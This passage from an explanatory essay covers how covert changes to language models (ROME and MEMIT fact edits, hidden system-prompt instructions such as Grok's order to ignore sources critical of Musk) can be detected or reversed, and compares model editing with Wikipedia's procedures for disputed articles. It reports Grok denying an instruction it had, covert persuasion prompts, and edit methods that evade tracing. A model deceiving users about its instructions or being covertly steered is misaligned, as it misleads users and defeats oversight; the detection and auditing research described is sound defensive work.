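One sentence in a prompt can also cover a whole subject, while a ROME edit changes only one association. An instruction to ignore sources that accuse Musk of spreading misinformation applies to questions in any wording and in many languages, because the model interprets it each time it answers.

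More people can change a prompt, too. The GSA would need Google's help to alter Gemini's weights, but an organisation that pays to use a hosted model normally writes its own instructions. A prompt change can also apply to just one product. xAI keeps separate prompts for Grok's website and X account, while a weight edit would affect every product that uses the edited copy.

A deployer can undo a prompt change by restoring the old text, as xAI did after the May episode. Undoing a change to the weights is also simple if the developer kept the previous file, unless it has since made other edits or done more training that it wants to keep.

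Someone who secretly changes a prompt can be found out. Colleagues may see the prompt, and users may get the chatbot to repeat it, which is how the February instruction came out.

### Why users cannot tell which one changed

Users can't tell from a changed answer whether someone gave the chatbot a new instruction or edited its weights. The interface doesn't show the prompt or the weights, and the chatbot's own explanation isn't good evidence. For example, Grok both described a political instruction and denied having one, while America.gov refused to discuss its instructions.

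If a chatbot's answer changes and then changes back within hours, someone has probably altered the prompt or a filter, though chance and stored replies have to be ruled out first. If the change lasts, its timing doesn't help identify the cause.

A more careful test is to ask the same model the same question without the product's system prompt. If the answer still differs from the one the model used to give, the prompt is probably not the cause. Developers can try this through a company's paid API, but most users never will. The company may also put hidden text before developers' requests, as xAI does with some Grok models.

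Without such a test, people may be unable to explain a change even when the prompt is published. After xAI removed the February instruction, Grok's answers about Musk and Trump stayed milder than before, and in tests in April, it no longer repeated its earlier criticism. xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suggested that the company might be using other controls, such as fine-tuning or adjusting the probabilities of certain outputs. A new model version or different search results could also have caused the change. Babuschkin replied "Good point" when someone called for xAI to be more open about its other controls.

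## Finding and undoing an edit

How easily someone can find an edit depends on what they can examine. A developer can compare a model's weights before and after a change. Someone who downloads a suspicious copy may have only the altered weights, and a ChatGPT user sees only the model's answers.

### With the original and the edited weights

The simplest method is to subtract one file from the other. Unchanged matrices give zeros, so the investigator can see which ones changed. A single ROME edit leaves a rank-one difference in one matrix, so every row of the difference is a multiple of the same row. In the worked example with the second C, subtracting W from W′ gives the rows (−2, 1) and (3, −1.5), and the second is −1.5 times the first. Ordinary training is very unlikely to leave this pattern in just one matrix.

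The difference can also help identify the subject of the edit. ROME makes each row a multiple of (C⁻¹k∗)ᵀ, so multiplying a row by C gives a multiple of the subject's key, k∗. In the example, (−2, 1) becomes (−1.5, 0), which is a multiple of k∗ = (1, 0). An investigator could in principle estimate C from Wikipedia text, as the editor did, then run the model on long lists of names to find one whose key is a multiple of the resulting vector.

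Other changes are harder to interpret. MEMIT alters several matrices, and a batch of 1,000 facts can leave a difference of rank up to 1,000 in each. Full fine-tuning alters nearly all the weights. If an uploader hides a fact edit in a model they also fine-tuned, subtracting the original weights gives the sum of both changes.

Researchers have begun to turn such differences into descriptions. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses many small changes with known effects to train an add-on that gets a fine-tuned model to describe how it has changed. It worked in two tests, one with hidden behaviours and one with newly taught knowledge. *Diff Mining* (2026) instead runs the original and fine-tuned models on the same texts and compares the scores they give to each possible next token. The tokens whose scores rose most across the texts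 indicate what the fine-tuning taught.

Someone who has the original model can undo an edit by restoring it. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) found that edits are fragile under later fine-tuning, so further training may also weaken an edit by accident. But nobody should rely on this to remove a false claim they haven't identified.

### With only the edited weights

*Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* tested what an investigator could do without having the original matrix or knowing which fact had changed. The first task was to infer the new object, such as "Paris" in the Space Needle edit.

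The researchers made 600 practice edits and recorded the new object in each. They put the edited matrices into the model one at a time, always with the same five meaningless tokens as input, and trained another part of the model to output the new object. They could then insert an unfamiliar edited matrix and read the edit's new object from the model's output. They tested the method on ROME edits, including some with relations that were not in the training set.

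To reverse an edit, the researchers used singular value decomposition to split the edited matrix into rank-one components, ordered by strength. ROME has to write the new fact very strongly for the model to output it, so the edit tends to be in the strongest components. They deleted these components and checked whether the model's next token matched the one it gave before the edit.

| Model | New object inferred, familiar relations (%) | New object inferred, unfamiliar relations (%) | Old answer restored by deleting one component (%) | Old answer restored, best result (%) |
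|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 99.4 | 99.7 | 87.1 | 94.5 |
| GPT-J | 97.6 | 94.4 | 32.3 | 80.0 |
| Llama 3 | 96.5 | 91.2 | 5.5 | 80.0 |
| Qwen2.5 | 91.2 | 87.5 | 31.9 | 62.9 |

The best results came from 10 to 15 deletions. One edit made GPT-2 XL place the headquarters of the Greek army in Glasgow instead of Athens, and the deletions restored the original answer. Another edit made Qwen name Nissan as the maker of the BMW 5 Series, and Qwen still answered Nissan after the deletions. Llama 3 did about as well on six general language tests after the deletions as before.

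These figures somewhat overstate how well the method would work for an investigator. The researchers chose the best number of deletions by checking against the original answers, which an investigator wouldn't have. They also made the practice edits on the original model, but anyone who has that model can find the edit by subtracting its weights from the suspect copy's. An investigator without the original would have to practise on the suspect copy, and the researchers didn't test that.

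Knowing the object also doesn't reveal the rest of the fact, since "Paris" could be the new location of a building, the birthplace of a politician or the headquarters of a company. A separate classifier correctly identified the relation from 30 possibilities 65% of the time on GPT-2 XL but only 27% of the time on Llama 3. Guessing would have been right about 4% of the time.

The editing method matters even more than the model. Tracing found over 99% of the objects that MEND inserted, but under 3% of AlphaEdit's. AlphaEdit makes the new object less dominant, so there is less for tracing to detect. Reversing AlphaEdit's edits on Llama 3 took 2,162 deletions and restored 64% of the old answers. Reversing MEMIT's edits restored at most 55% of the old answers on Qwen and 75% on a Mistral model.

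An investigator may first want to know whether anyone has edited the model. In the GPT models, more than 80% of the rows in a ROME update point the same way, which makes the rows of the edited matrix unusually alike. This similarity identifies the edited layer in those models but not in Llama 3, where about half the rows point the opposite way. An investigator can also delete between 0 and 15 of the matrix's strongest components and count how many different continuations the model gives for the same ordinary text. GPT-J gave an average of 2.46 different continuations with an edited matrix and 1.37 with an unedited one. The gap was smaller for Llama 3, at 1.84 against 1.36.

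### Old facts that survive an edit

An edit can be undone without the original because the old fact is often still in the model. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) argue in *One Mask to Rule Them All* that ROME and MEMIT suppress facts instead of overwriting them. In their example, an edit makes a model say that Marie Curie discovered krypton, while other parts of the model still contain the information that she discovered radium.

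The researchers looked for a set of weights that every edit depends on. They used a mask, which sets selected weights in the edited matrix to zero. They trained one mask on 3,000 ROME edits at once to make the old answer more probable than the new one, while removing few weights and otherwise changing the model's output as little as possible. They then applied the same mask to 1,700 edits it had not been trained on.

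On these new edits, the old answer became more probable than the planted one in 82% of cases for GPT-2 XL, 79% for a small Llama model and 68% for Qwen. Similar masks for MEMIT reversed 70 to 78% of edits. For relations absent from the training, the ROME mask reversed 77% of edits on GPT-2 XL and 59% on Llama. This test is lenient, because a third answer could still be more probable than both. The model's top answer matched the original model's in 60 to 78% of cases.

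Holmov and colleagues also measured what each layer contributed to the answer. In GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit made the edited layer's contribution 35 times larger than normal. Attention in later layers picked up this signal and carried it to the answer, and the mask removed this surge in attention. The later feed-forward modules continued much as they had before the edit. Much of what the model had learned about the old fact is therefore still there, which helps explain why edited models reason so poorly from a new one.

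Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026), in *The Anatomy of an Edit*, independently found that attention in the middle and later layers does most to promote the new answer. They attribute suppression of the old fact to attention and feed-forward modules working together, so the two accounts differ in detail.

Sometimes a user can bring back the old fact without changing the weights. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) describes a model edited to name a new US president. When the researchers added the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" to the prompt, the model returned to its original answer. An investigator who suspects a particular edit could likewise mention the answer they think someone has removed.

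The mask may also block edits. When Holmov and colleagues kept it in place during editing, ROME's success rate fell from 98% to 38%. A developer could use this to protect a model from careless changes, but anyone who has downloaded the weights can remove the mask before editing. The study covers only ROME and MEMIT, and other editing methods might not leave the old fact intact or might depend on different weights.

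### With access to internal activity

An investigator who can run the model and record its internal activity can test whether a particular fact has been edited. *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2025) trained classifiers to do this on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, using the model's last internal vector before it answers and its 1,000 highest probabilities for the next token. The classifiers needed only 126 examples, half of them edited facts.

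The results are F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged facts that were real edits with the share of real edits that the classifier flagged. Classifiers trained on an unedited model scored between 46 and 50. The last column shows results from a harder test, which used different facts and a related fine-tuned model.

| Editing method | F1, standard test | F1, unfamiliar facts and a related model |
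|---|---|---|
| ROME | 91–98 | 83–91 |
| MEMIT | 74–89 | 70–77 |
| MEND | 54–81 | Not tested |
| MALMEN | 62–76 | 7–64 |

ROME edits are easy to spot because the model becomes unusually confident about the edited facts. MEND also raises the model's confidence in facts it didn't edit, while MALMEN barely raises confidence at all. The classifiers for detecting edits transferred well to a fine-tuned version of the same model, but the traces MALMEN leaves differ from one set of facts to another. A classifier trained on one set scored 26 on the other for GPT-J and 7 for GPT-2 XL, so it missed nearly all the edits.

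The classifiers also assume that the investigator knows the editing method and has a list of facts to check. False alarms would be a serious problem with a long list. In the best case, a ROME test on GPT-J, the classifier caught 97% of the edits and wrongly flagged about 1.4% of the other facts. Those rates are very good when half the facts are edits, but if an investigator checked 10,000 facts and only one was an edit, the classifier would flag about 140 unedited facts along with it. The classifier would be more useful for checking a few answers that already look suspicious.

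Using only the ten highest probabilities worked nearly as well in most cases. Some companies share these probabilities with paying developers, so an outsider could try this test on a hosted model without seeing its weights.

### Watching a hosted model from outside

The probabilities can also reveal that a hosted model has changed. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent the letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints (models as served by particular companies) and recorded the probabilities for the first token of the reply. These fluctuate slightly, so the researchers compared one day's averages with the next day's. Monitoring one endpoint this way would cost 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices.

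Over more than four months, they found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, which users might expect to stay fixed. When they asked four companies about earlier cases, xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect changes to a model from its replies alone. This is useful because only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, returned probabilities. The researchers searched for prompts on which a model is almost evenly split between two first tokens, because a tiny change to the model can tip it towards one of them. Over 23 days, 8 of 53 endpoints changed. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one case, in which the provider had replaced a Mistral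 model with a different model twice the size.

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) uses one fixed set of ordinary prompts for every model, so testers don't have to search for special ones. If the hosted model is supposed to be a public one, a tester can also compare its answers with those of an authentic copy on their own computer. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) does this with queries that don't look like a test, because a dishonest provider could send recognisable tests to the genuine model.

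None of these methods can identify a fact edit. New hardware can also shift the output, and a tester who detects a change in the reply to "x" learns nothing about how the model now describes an election. The two monitoring studies tested fine-tuning, deleted weights and random noise, but not fact edits. In the first, fine-tuning through a small add-on was the hardest change to detect. A ROME edit might be even harder to detect with an unrelated prompt, because ROME is designed not to change the model's responses to ordinary inputs.

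### Asking the same question over time

To find out whether a chatbot's account of an election has changed, someone has to ask it about the election repeatedly, starting before the change. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) collected 12,638 questions for this kind of comparison. Some had answers that news events shouldn't affect, such as a candidate's voting record before 2024. If the chatbot's answer to one of these questions changes, the most likely cause is a change to the model.

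Testing the public product also matters, because the version that developers pay to access directly doesn't come with the same instructions. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) put two prompts to five chatbot set-ups twice a day for 30 days, through their public websites. It cites an earlier audit of three chatbots in which up to 53% of prompts got answers of differing accuracy when repeated in new chats.

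With that much variation, one changed answer is weak evidence of an edit. Suppose a chatbot normally refuses a question one time in five. A single refusal is unremarkable, but five in a row would happen by chance only once in about 3,000 attempts, if the replies are independent. They aren't independent if the system stores a reply and sends it again, so five copies of one refusal should be counted as one.

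A tester also has to guess the right subject. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), researchers secretly instructed a chatbot to argue about universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment to everyone. They note that outside observers could detect covert persuasion because it has to appear in what the chatbot says. But the chatbot raised UBI in only about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten participants never encountered it. At that rate, an observer who held 20 ordinary conversations would have about an even chance of seeing the subject come up at least once. Asking about UBI directly might have exposed the instruction much sooner, but the observer would have needed to suspect it already.

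### How personal memory complicates outside checks

Two people can also get different answers because the chatbot remembers different things about them. Princeton researchers measured this in ChatGPT in the last days before the November 2026 US midterms. They published early results in *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Center for Information Technology Policy, 2026). They recruited 160 users in five states with close Senate races. A browser extension sent the same questions through each person's account, twice with memory on and twice with it off.

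Repeating each question accounted for chance variation in ChatGPT's answers. Two AI models from different companies rated each answer from −3 (favouring the Democrats) to +3 (favouring the Republicans), with no indication of whether memory was on. An answer with memory and one without differed by about 0.1 points more than two answers without memory did. Answers also moved slightly towards the user's party when memory was on.

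The slant came from what the answers emphasised, while their tone and sources stayed much the same. ChatGPT openly recommended a candidate in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice.

A memory effect this small couldn't explain why a chatbot names the winner of an election in the morning and refuses to in the afternoon, but it could easily hide a subtler change. If a company told its chatbot to stress one party's achievements a little more, a user who noticed might attribute the change to memory. A tester with a new account would avoid the effects of memory but also miss any instruction that applied only to users with a certain history.

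The Princeton design suggests a better check, sending the same questions through the same people's accounts before and after a suspected change, with memory on and off. Switching memory off doesn't remove every difference between accounts, because the model may still receive a user's name and approximate location. The audit also needs volunteers to share their answers, so it is much harder to run every day than a test that sends the letter "x".

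### What each observer could catch

| Observer | Fact edit | Fine-tuning | New prompt or filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor inside the company, with old and new files | Yes, including which matrices changed | Yes, though what it taught may be unclear | Yes, by comparing the old and new text |
| Someone with a downloaded copy and the public original | Yes | Yes | Doesn't arise, since they write their own prompt |
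| Someone with only the altered copy | Often with ROME or MEND, rarely with AlphaEdit | Only by testing particular claims | Doesn't arise |
| Outside tester of a hosted model | Only by asking about the right fact | Often, but not what it changed | Yes, if they test the public product on the right subject |
| Ordinary user | Only if they know the right answer | The same | A refusal or a sudden reversal, but not its cause |

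Most people use hosted chatbots, so those who need protection from edits mostly lack the best tools for detecting them. The most practical approach for an outsider is to use cheap monitoring to detect changes in a model, then question it closely on subjects that somebody might want to influence. A careful edit to an obscure fact would probably go undetected by both methods.

### Why detection cannot settle whether an edit was legitimate

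Methods that examine weights or internal activity all look for traces of how someone made a change, and true and false edits can leave the same traces. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* gives the example of updating Germany's chancellor from Olaf Scholz to Friedrich Merz. A ROME edit making this update would leave a rank-one difference, just as the edit behind PoisonGPT's false claim about the moon landing did. If an investigator deleted the strongest components without asking what the edit was for, the model might go back to naming Scholz.

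A model that passes every test can still be wrong, because it may have learned a falsehood in its original training. If a developer favoured one side from the start, there is also no earlier version to compare the model with.

An investigator could use a list of office-holders to check whether the chancellor edit is true, but would need the company's records to find out whether the person who made it had permission.

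## How Wikipedia settles disputed content, compared with a model

Anyone can look up who changed a Wikipedia article, when, and what reason they gave. Since 2001, the volunteers who write the encyclopedia have developed rules for articles on which people strongly disagree. One of the hardest cases is the English-language article "Gaza genocide", about Israel's conduct in the Gaza Strip since October 2023, which has been through most of the dispute procedure.

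Wikipedia's article on the Gaza genocide was titled "Allegations of genocide in the 2023 Israeli attack on Gaza" until July 2024, when editors renamed it after two months of debate. By autumn 2025, its first sentence described the "ongoing, intentional, and systematic destruction of the Palestinian people" as fact, without attribution. According to *Wikipedia co-founder joins editing conflict over the Gaza genocide page*, an editor locked the article on 28 October 2025. A few days later, Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales wrote on its discussion page that it "requires immediate correction".

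Some people assumed that Wales had ordered the lock. Al Jazeera's *Why did Wikipedia editor block edits to the ‘Gaza genocide’ page?* (2025) first reported that Wales had locked the page, but was later corrected. In November 2026, a year after Wales's complaint, the page's first sentence still made the claim in the same words.

### A public history of every change

Wikipedia keeps the old versions of each article. The history page lists every edit with its time, the editor's username and usually a short explanation. Readers can compare any two versions in a "diff", which shows the added and removed words. Anyone with permission to edit the article can revert a change in a click or two, and the rejected version stays in the history.

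An edit to a model's weights also has a diff, but it consists of numbers, and the file doesn't record who made the change.

A system prompt is text, so an ordinary diff can show what changed. xAI's public collection of Grok's prompts is probably the closest thing a major chatbot has had to a Wikipedia history page. But xAI updated the collection by hand, and it lacked at least one important line. Wikipedia's software both publishes and records each edit, so an editor can't change an article and forget to update the history.

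### Sources instead of opinions

Wikipedia's main rules include verifiability and neutrality. Verifiability requires editors to cite a reliable published source for any claim they add that others might challenge. Neutrality requires articles to represent the significant views in reliable sources fairly and in proportion to their prominence. Neither rule depends on what editors think is true.

The argument over Wikipedia's "Gaza genocide" article was largely about sources. Wales called the claim of genocide "highly contested", as Semafor's *Wikipedia founder says ‘Gaza genocide’ page lacked neutrality* (2025) reported. He wanted the article to open by saying that governments, non-governmental organisations and legal bodies had variously made or rejected the claim. Defenders of the existing opening could cite a United Nations commission of inquiry, the International Association of Genocide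 Scholars and many academics. They argued that Wikipedia gives scholarship more weight than government statements. Israel and its supporters denied the charge, and the International Court of Justice had not ruled on the case that South Africa brought in 2023.

Both sides said they were defending neutrality. Wales called it "non-negotiable" and said editors could not override it by agreement, according to Israel National News. Those who disagreed with him thought neutrality meant following the best sources, even when governments object. The rule didn't settle the dispute, but it made some arguments irrelevant, such as those based on an editor's personal view of the war.

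Editors also argue about which sources are reliable. In June 2024 they concluded that the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a US organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, was generally unreliable on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. An administrator assessed the discussion and published the reasons for the decision. The ADL protested that the ruling was part of a campaign to discredit it.

A company makes similar choices when it decides which sources its chatbot should use. The ADL could read Wikipedia's reasons and dispute them, but xAI didn't explain its chatbot's February 2025 instruction to ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump until after users had found it.

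### Discussion and consensus

Every Wikipedia article has a public talk page where editors argue about its content. If they can't agree, one of them can open a request for comment, which invites editors from across the site to give their views and usually runs for about a month. Someone who took no part in the dispute then reads the discussion and decides whether it produced a consensus. That person should consider how well each argument fits Wikipedia's policies, as well as how many editors support each side.

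Jewish Journal described the arguments over the 2024 title, "Gaza genocide". Supporters said that it was the most common term in reliable sources, and that a title, such as "Extraterrestrial life", doesn't assert that its subject is real. Opponents replied that other questionable titles were qualified in the opening text, or should change too, and that many sources disputed the allegation against Israel. By the time Wales intervened, the disagreement was about the article's first sentence, where the "Extraterrestrial life" argument didn't help because a sentence does assert something.

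Editors had reportedly finished a request for comment on that sentence less than a month earlier, with about two-thirds in favour of stating the claim as fact. Wales's founder status did not give him a deciding vote, and many editors on the talk page objected to his intervention. By contrast, when Musk objected to Grok's answer about threats to Western civilization, the answer changed.

Editors can also abuse the discussion process. A complaint on Wikipedia's arbitration enforcement page concerned the article on the Israel–Hamas war. After repeated reverts and at least two failed discussions about the article's third paragraph, an editor opened a request for comment. Someone already involved in the dispute closed it a few hours later, when only three people had given their views. The complaint form requires links to the diffs, so others could check each step.

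A chatbot user who disagrees with an answer can usually send feedback, but other users can't see it and the company doesn't have to reply. xAI said it would let the public comment on changes to Grok's prompts, which is closer to a Wikipedia talk page. But it gave the public no part in deciding what the prompts should say.

### Who may edit

Anyone can edit most Wikipedia articles, but administrators can restrict a page when disputes or vandalism become hard to control. Wikipedia's protection policy defines several levels of restriction. Semi-protection keeps out unregistered users and the newest accounts. Extended confirmed protection requires an account that is at least 30 days old and has made more than 500 edits. Full protection allows only administrators to edit.

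Wikipedia gives articles about the Israeli–Palestinian conflict extended confirmed protection by default, which limits editing to established accounts. This makes it harder for campaigners to create new accounts and rewrite an article, but it also excludes knowledgeable newcomers. The World Jewish Congress has complained that the restriction prevents many Israelis from editing articles on subjects they know well.

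The October 2025 lock was stricter and temporary, due to end on 4 November or earlier if editors resolved their disputes. A lock freezes the article as it stands, which benefits whoever edited it last. Gizmodo's *Wikipedia Article on Gaza Genocide Locked Over Alleged Bias* quotes Wales calling the article "particularly egregious" while nobody could change its text.

In Wikipedia's terms, a hosted model such as ChatGPT is under permanent full protection, which means only administrators can edit it, and outsiders don't know who those administrators are. With an open-weight model, anyone can edit their own copy, but their edits don't change anyone else's.

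### Rules for editors' behaviour

Wikipedia designates some especially troublesome subjects as contentious topics and gives administrators extra powers over them. On articles about the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, an editor may normally revert others' work only once a day on each page. Administrators can ban people from the topic without banning them from the whole site.

Wikipedia's editors elect a panel of volunteers, the Arbitration Committee, to handle the worst disputes. The committee rules on editors' conduct and leaves decisions about content to them. In January 2025 it banned eight editors, six pro-Palestinian and two pro-Israel, from the topic of the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, according to The Times of Israel's *Edit wars over Israel spur rare ban of 8 Wikipedia editors*.

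The committee also created a new penalty, which Bri (2025) summarised in *Palestine-Israel articles 5 has closed* for Wikipedia's community newspaper. In any 30-day period, an editor under this restriction can make no more than a third of their edits to pages about the conflict, counting edits to articles, drafts and their talk pages. The restriction seems meant to discourage people from using Wikipedia only to fight over one subject. It applies regardless of the editor's opinions.

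Wikipedia's rules also apply to its founders. In June 2026 editors indefinitely banned co-founder Larry Sanger on a charge of canvassing, which means recruiting outsiders to influence a discussion (Bandler, 2026, *Wikipedia bans co-founder indefinitely for promoting ‘anti-bias initiative’*). The discussion was about a proposal to make the site more open to views that Sanger considers disfavoured. Sanger denied the charge and called Wikipedia "more of a mob-rule anarchy than ever". Techdirt's *Wikipedia Banned Its Co-Founder Because Its Rules Mostly Work, Actually* (2026) argued that the proposal itself was allowed, and that the offence was how Sanger promoted it. The community that Sanger accused of bias also judged his case, so the ban doesn't show that the decision was fair.

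Wikipedia requires paid editors to disclose that they are paid. It discourages people from directly editing articles in which they have a personal or financial interest, and asks them to propose changes on the talk page instead. In 2013, Wikipedia editors banned the online communications editor of NGO Monitor, a pro-Israel group, from articles on the Arab-Israeli conflict for concealing the job, making biased edits and misusing a second account.

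Nearly everyone who can edit a chatbot's answers works for an organisation with an interest in those answers. On Wikipedia, an xAI employee who wanted to remove criticism of Musk would have to declare the connection and ask somebody else to make the change. At xAI, an employee could make that change to Grok on their own, without disclosing it to the public.

Wikipedia is strictest about living people. Editors are supposed to delete a damaging claim about them without waiting for a discussion if it has no good source, and anyone who wants to restore it has to justify it. This rule covers what the Gaza article says about named Israeli officials and soldiers. Editors delete only the claim and keep the rest of the article, whereas removing a person's name from a chatbot's replies, as Robby Starbuck says Meta did, also suppresses accurate information about that person.

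### Evidence that the procedure works

The best evidence for letting opponents edit together is *The wisdom of polarized crowds* (2019), by Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues. They estimated each editor's politics from whether that person contributed more to liberal or conservative articles. Articles with a balance of committed editors from both sides were of higher quality than those whose editors mostly agreed. The effect was clearest for political articles but also appeared in articles on social issues and science. Mixed groups had longer debates and cited Wikipedia's policies more.

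This doesn't prove that conflict improves an article. Editors choose what to work on, and a prominent article may attract both opposing sides and more skilled writers. Quality also isn't the same as neutrality, since an article can be thorough and well sourced but still slanted. But the finding is evidence against the idea that a company should assign disputed subjects only to people with no strong views.

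*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) summarises research on political bias in Wikipedia. Earlier studies found Wikipedia mostly neutral overall but less neutral on politics, and the size and direction of the bias in articles on US politics changed over time. One common explanation is that editors are disproportionately young, white, Western and male, and often cite people like themselves.

### Capture, campaigns and political pressure

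The procedure failed badly on Croatian Wikipedia. In 2021 the Wikimedia Foundation, the US charity that hosts Wikipedia, published an investigation into years of disinformation there, including Holocaust revisionism. A group of nationalist administrators had controlled the site for about a decade and used their powers against editors who disagreed. Croatian Wikipedia had a public edit history, talk pages and a neutrality rule throughout, but too few independent editors with the power to enforce the rules. A company that copied every Wikipedia rule could also gain little if everyone enforcing the rules answered to the same executive.

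Organised groups have also tried to influence the English edition. In 2008 leaked emails appeared to show a pro-Israel group, CAMERA, planning to have its supporters edit other subjects until they became administrators and could favour their own side. At least five editors received lifetime bans. In 2024 Jewish Insider reported that volunteers from a pro-Palestinian coalition, Tech for Palestine, had coordinated their editing through the chat service Discord. It cited a conservative estimate of 260 edits to 114 articles.

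A ban doesn't remove an editor's past work. The ADL's *Damage Done* (October 2026) complains that nobody reviewed what banned editors had written. Its main figure, as reported in The Yeshiva World's *WIKIPEDIA BIAS*, is that 91% of one banned editor's changes were still there. The ADL is a party to this dispute, and the figure covers one person. The committee bans people for how they behave, so much of what they wrote may be accurate, but if the ADL is right that nobody checked, readers can't assume it is. A company that dismisses an employee for an unauthorised edit to a model would have the same problem with that employee's earlier edits, which would be harder to find.

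The public record that lets people check a Wikipedia editor's work also helps anyone who wants to intimidate the editor. In January 2025 The Forward reported that the Heritage Foundation, a conservative US think tank, planned to expose the identities of editors whose work it considered antisemitic. In April the interim US attorney for Washington accused the Wikimedia Foundation of letting foreign actors spread propaganda, and suggested that this could affect its tax-exempt status. Republicans on a House committee began an investigation in August. Usernames give editors some protection, and a public record of edits to a model might need something similar for junior staff.

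Pressure on Wikipedia can also affect chatbots, which get a large share of their information from it, according to Semafor. In November 2026, Tech for Palestine's *Israel Is Attacking Wikipedia* argued that attempts to influence the encyclopedia are partly attempts to shape what AI systems learn. Its account is as partisan as the ADL's, but the general mechanism is plausible. If a developer collects training data while a false sentence is in Wikipedia, the model may keep repeating the sentence long after an editor has removed it.

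### Where the comparison breaks down

An article can present both sides of a disagreement. Further down, the Gaza article lists bodies that have found genocide and reports Israel's denial, with a source for each. A chatbot can also describe both sides if its training, its instructions or the documents it retrieves lead it to do so. But a ROME edit inserts a single object, with no place for "according to". Wales and the other editors were arguing about those words, so they couldn't have expressed their disagreement through ROME edits. One side would have had to ask for "genocide" and the other for a different object.

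An edit to a Wikipedia article also affects only that article. If an editor rewrites the first sentence of the article on Gaza, the article on Rwanda doesn't change. But an edit to a model's answer about Gaza could damage its answers on related subjects, as the edits to politicians' positions did.

Wikipedia editors can ask the site to notify them whenever a particular article changes. Nobody can do that for a model's account of Gaza, because the model has no article on Gaza and writes a new answer to each question. A developer can test a fixed list of questions after each change to the model, but users will always ask questions that aren't on the list.

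Reverting a Wikipedia edit restores the page for everyone who loads it afterwards, although copies on other websites may keep the reverted text. The developer of a hosted model can do much the same by reloading the previous weights. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, the developer can publish a correction but can't make them install it.

Wikipedia is also divided by language. In 2021, its Hebrew edition changed "occupation" to "rule" in the title of its article on Israeli control of the West Bank, while the English edition kept "occupation". Each edition has its own editors, so a group that gains control of one doesn't control the others. A company usually serves all languages from one set of model weights, so a person with access to those weights could try to change an answer in every language.

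### When several parties edit one model

*COLLABEDIT* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way for organisations to edit a model together, but it handles disagreement very differently from Wikipedia. It is designed for parties that want to add facts to a shared model without showing one another their requests. Each party edits its own copy and sends the change to a central server, which combines the changes into one model.

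Simply averaging the copies works badly. With ten parties, each edit ends up at a tenth of its original strength. The researchers instead calculate the change that a single MEMIT edit would have made if one party had held all the facts. With party i's keys in Kᵢ and its gaps in Rᵢ, MEMIT's formula gives that party's own change as:

Δᵢ = RᵢKᵢᵀ(C + KᵢKᵢᵀ)⁻¹

Multiplying this by (C + KᵢKᵢᵀ) cancels the balance that the party struck between its own facts and the old ones, and leaves RᵢKᵢᵀ. The server does this for every party, adds the results and balances them once against the old knowledge and everyone's new facts:

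Δ = Σᵢ Δᵢ(C + KᵢKᵢᵀ) × (C + Σⱼ KⱼKⱼᵀ)⁻¹

The server needs only KᵢKᵢᵀ from each party. An attacker could reconstruct much of the requests' text from the keys themselves, but many different sets of keys give the same KᵢKᵢᵀ.

The researchers first published this work as *CollabEdit* (2024). In one test, ten parties each made 500 edits to GPT-J, and the combined model preferred the new answer to the old one 99.1% of the time. The rate was 99.3% when one party made all 5,000 edits, and 54.7% when the researchers averaged the parties' copies. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) argues that the exact match depends on MEMIT's formula, and derives another merging method for editors like AlphaEdit.

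These results apply to parties whose facts don't conflict. Suppose instead that two parties want different answers to the same question. In the worked example with the second C, the layer's output for k∗ starts at (2, 0). If one party asks for (0, 3) and the other for (0, −3), the combined formula gives about (0.55, 0). The two requests cancel out in the second number, and neither party gets what it wanted. Two Wikipedia editors who disagreed could each have a sentence with a source in the article, but the layer can produce only one output for k∗.

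In one example, one party wanted the model to say that a program called "fpart" is used for "data migration" and the other wanted "data transfer". The edited model gave both answers a high probability. The researchers chose one answer to keep from each of 1,000 pairs of conflicting edits, and the model produced it only 37% of the time. They then had the party behind that answer add related facts to support it, which raised the rate to 77.6%. Cao and colleagues similarly planted evidence to make false claims about politicians more convincing.

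*CollabEdit* says there is "no objective standard" for deciding which of two conflicting edits to keep, and suggests rules such as first come, first served. If the edits arrive in different rounds, the later one overwrites the earlier one. Wikipedia editors can partly solve this problem by comparing sources. The server in *CollabEdit* can't do that because it never receives the edit requests. A disagreement may go unnoticed until one party complains that its edit didn't work.

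Even when parties agree, their edits can interfere with one another. After 1,000 rounds of unrelated edits, GPT-J's score on reworded questions about the first batch of facts fell from 96.1 to 76.9. When the researchers updated C to include the newer facts, the score fell only to 91.6. They also assumed that every party is honest, so the results don't show how the method would handle a campaign like those on Wikipedia.

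*CollabEdit* suits hospitals or companies that agree on the facts and need to keep their data private. A public dispute needs almost the opposite design, in which everyone can read the proposed change and the evidence for it.

### Grokipedia

xAI's online encyclopedia, Grokipedia, keeps Wikipedia's readable pages and citations but gives the editor's job to a model. Musk launched it on 27 October 2025 as an alternative to Wikipedia, which Musk considers politically biased. According to *Epistemic Substitution* (2025), Grok writes and revises the articles and chooses their citations. Users can suggest changes, but Grok decides whether to make them, and it is unclear how it weighs one suggestion against another.

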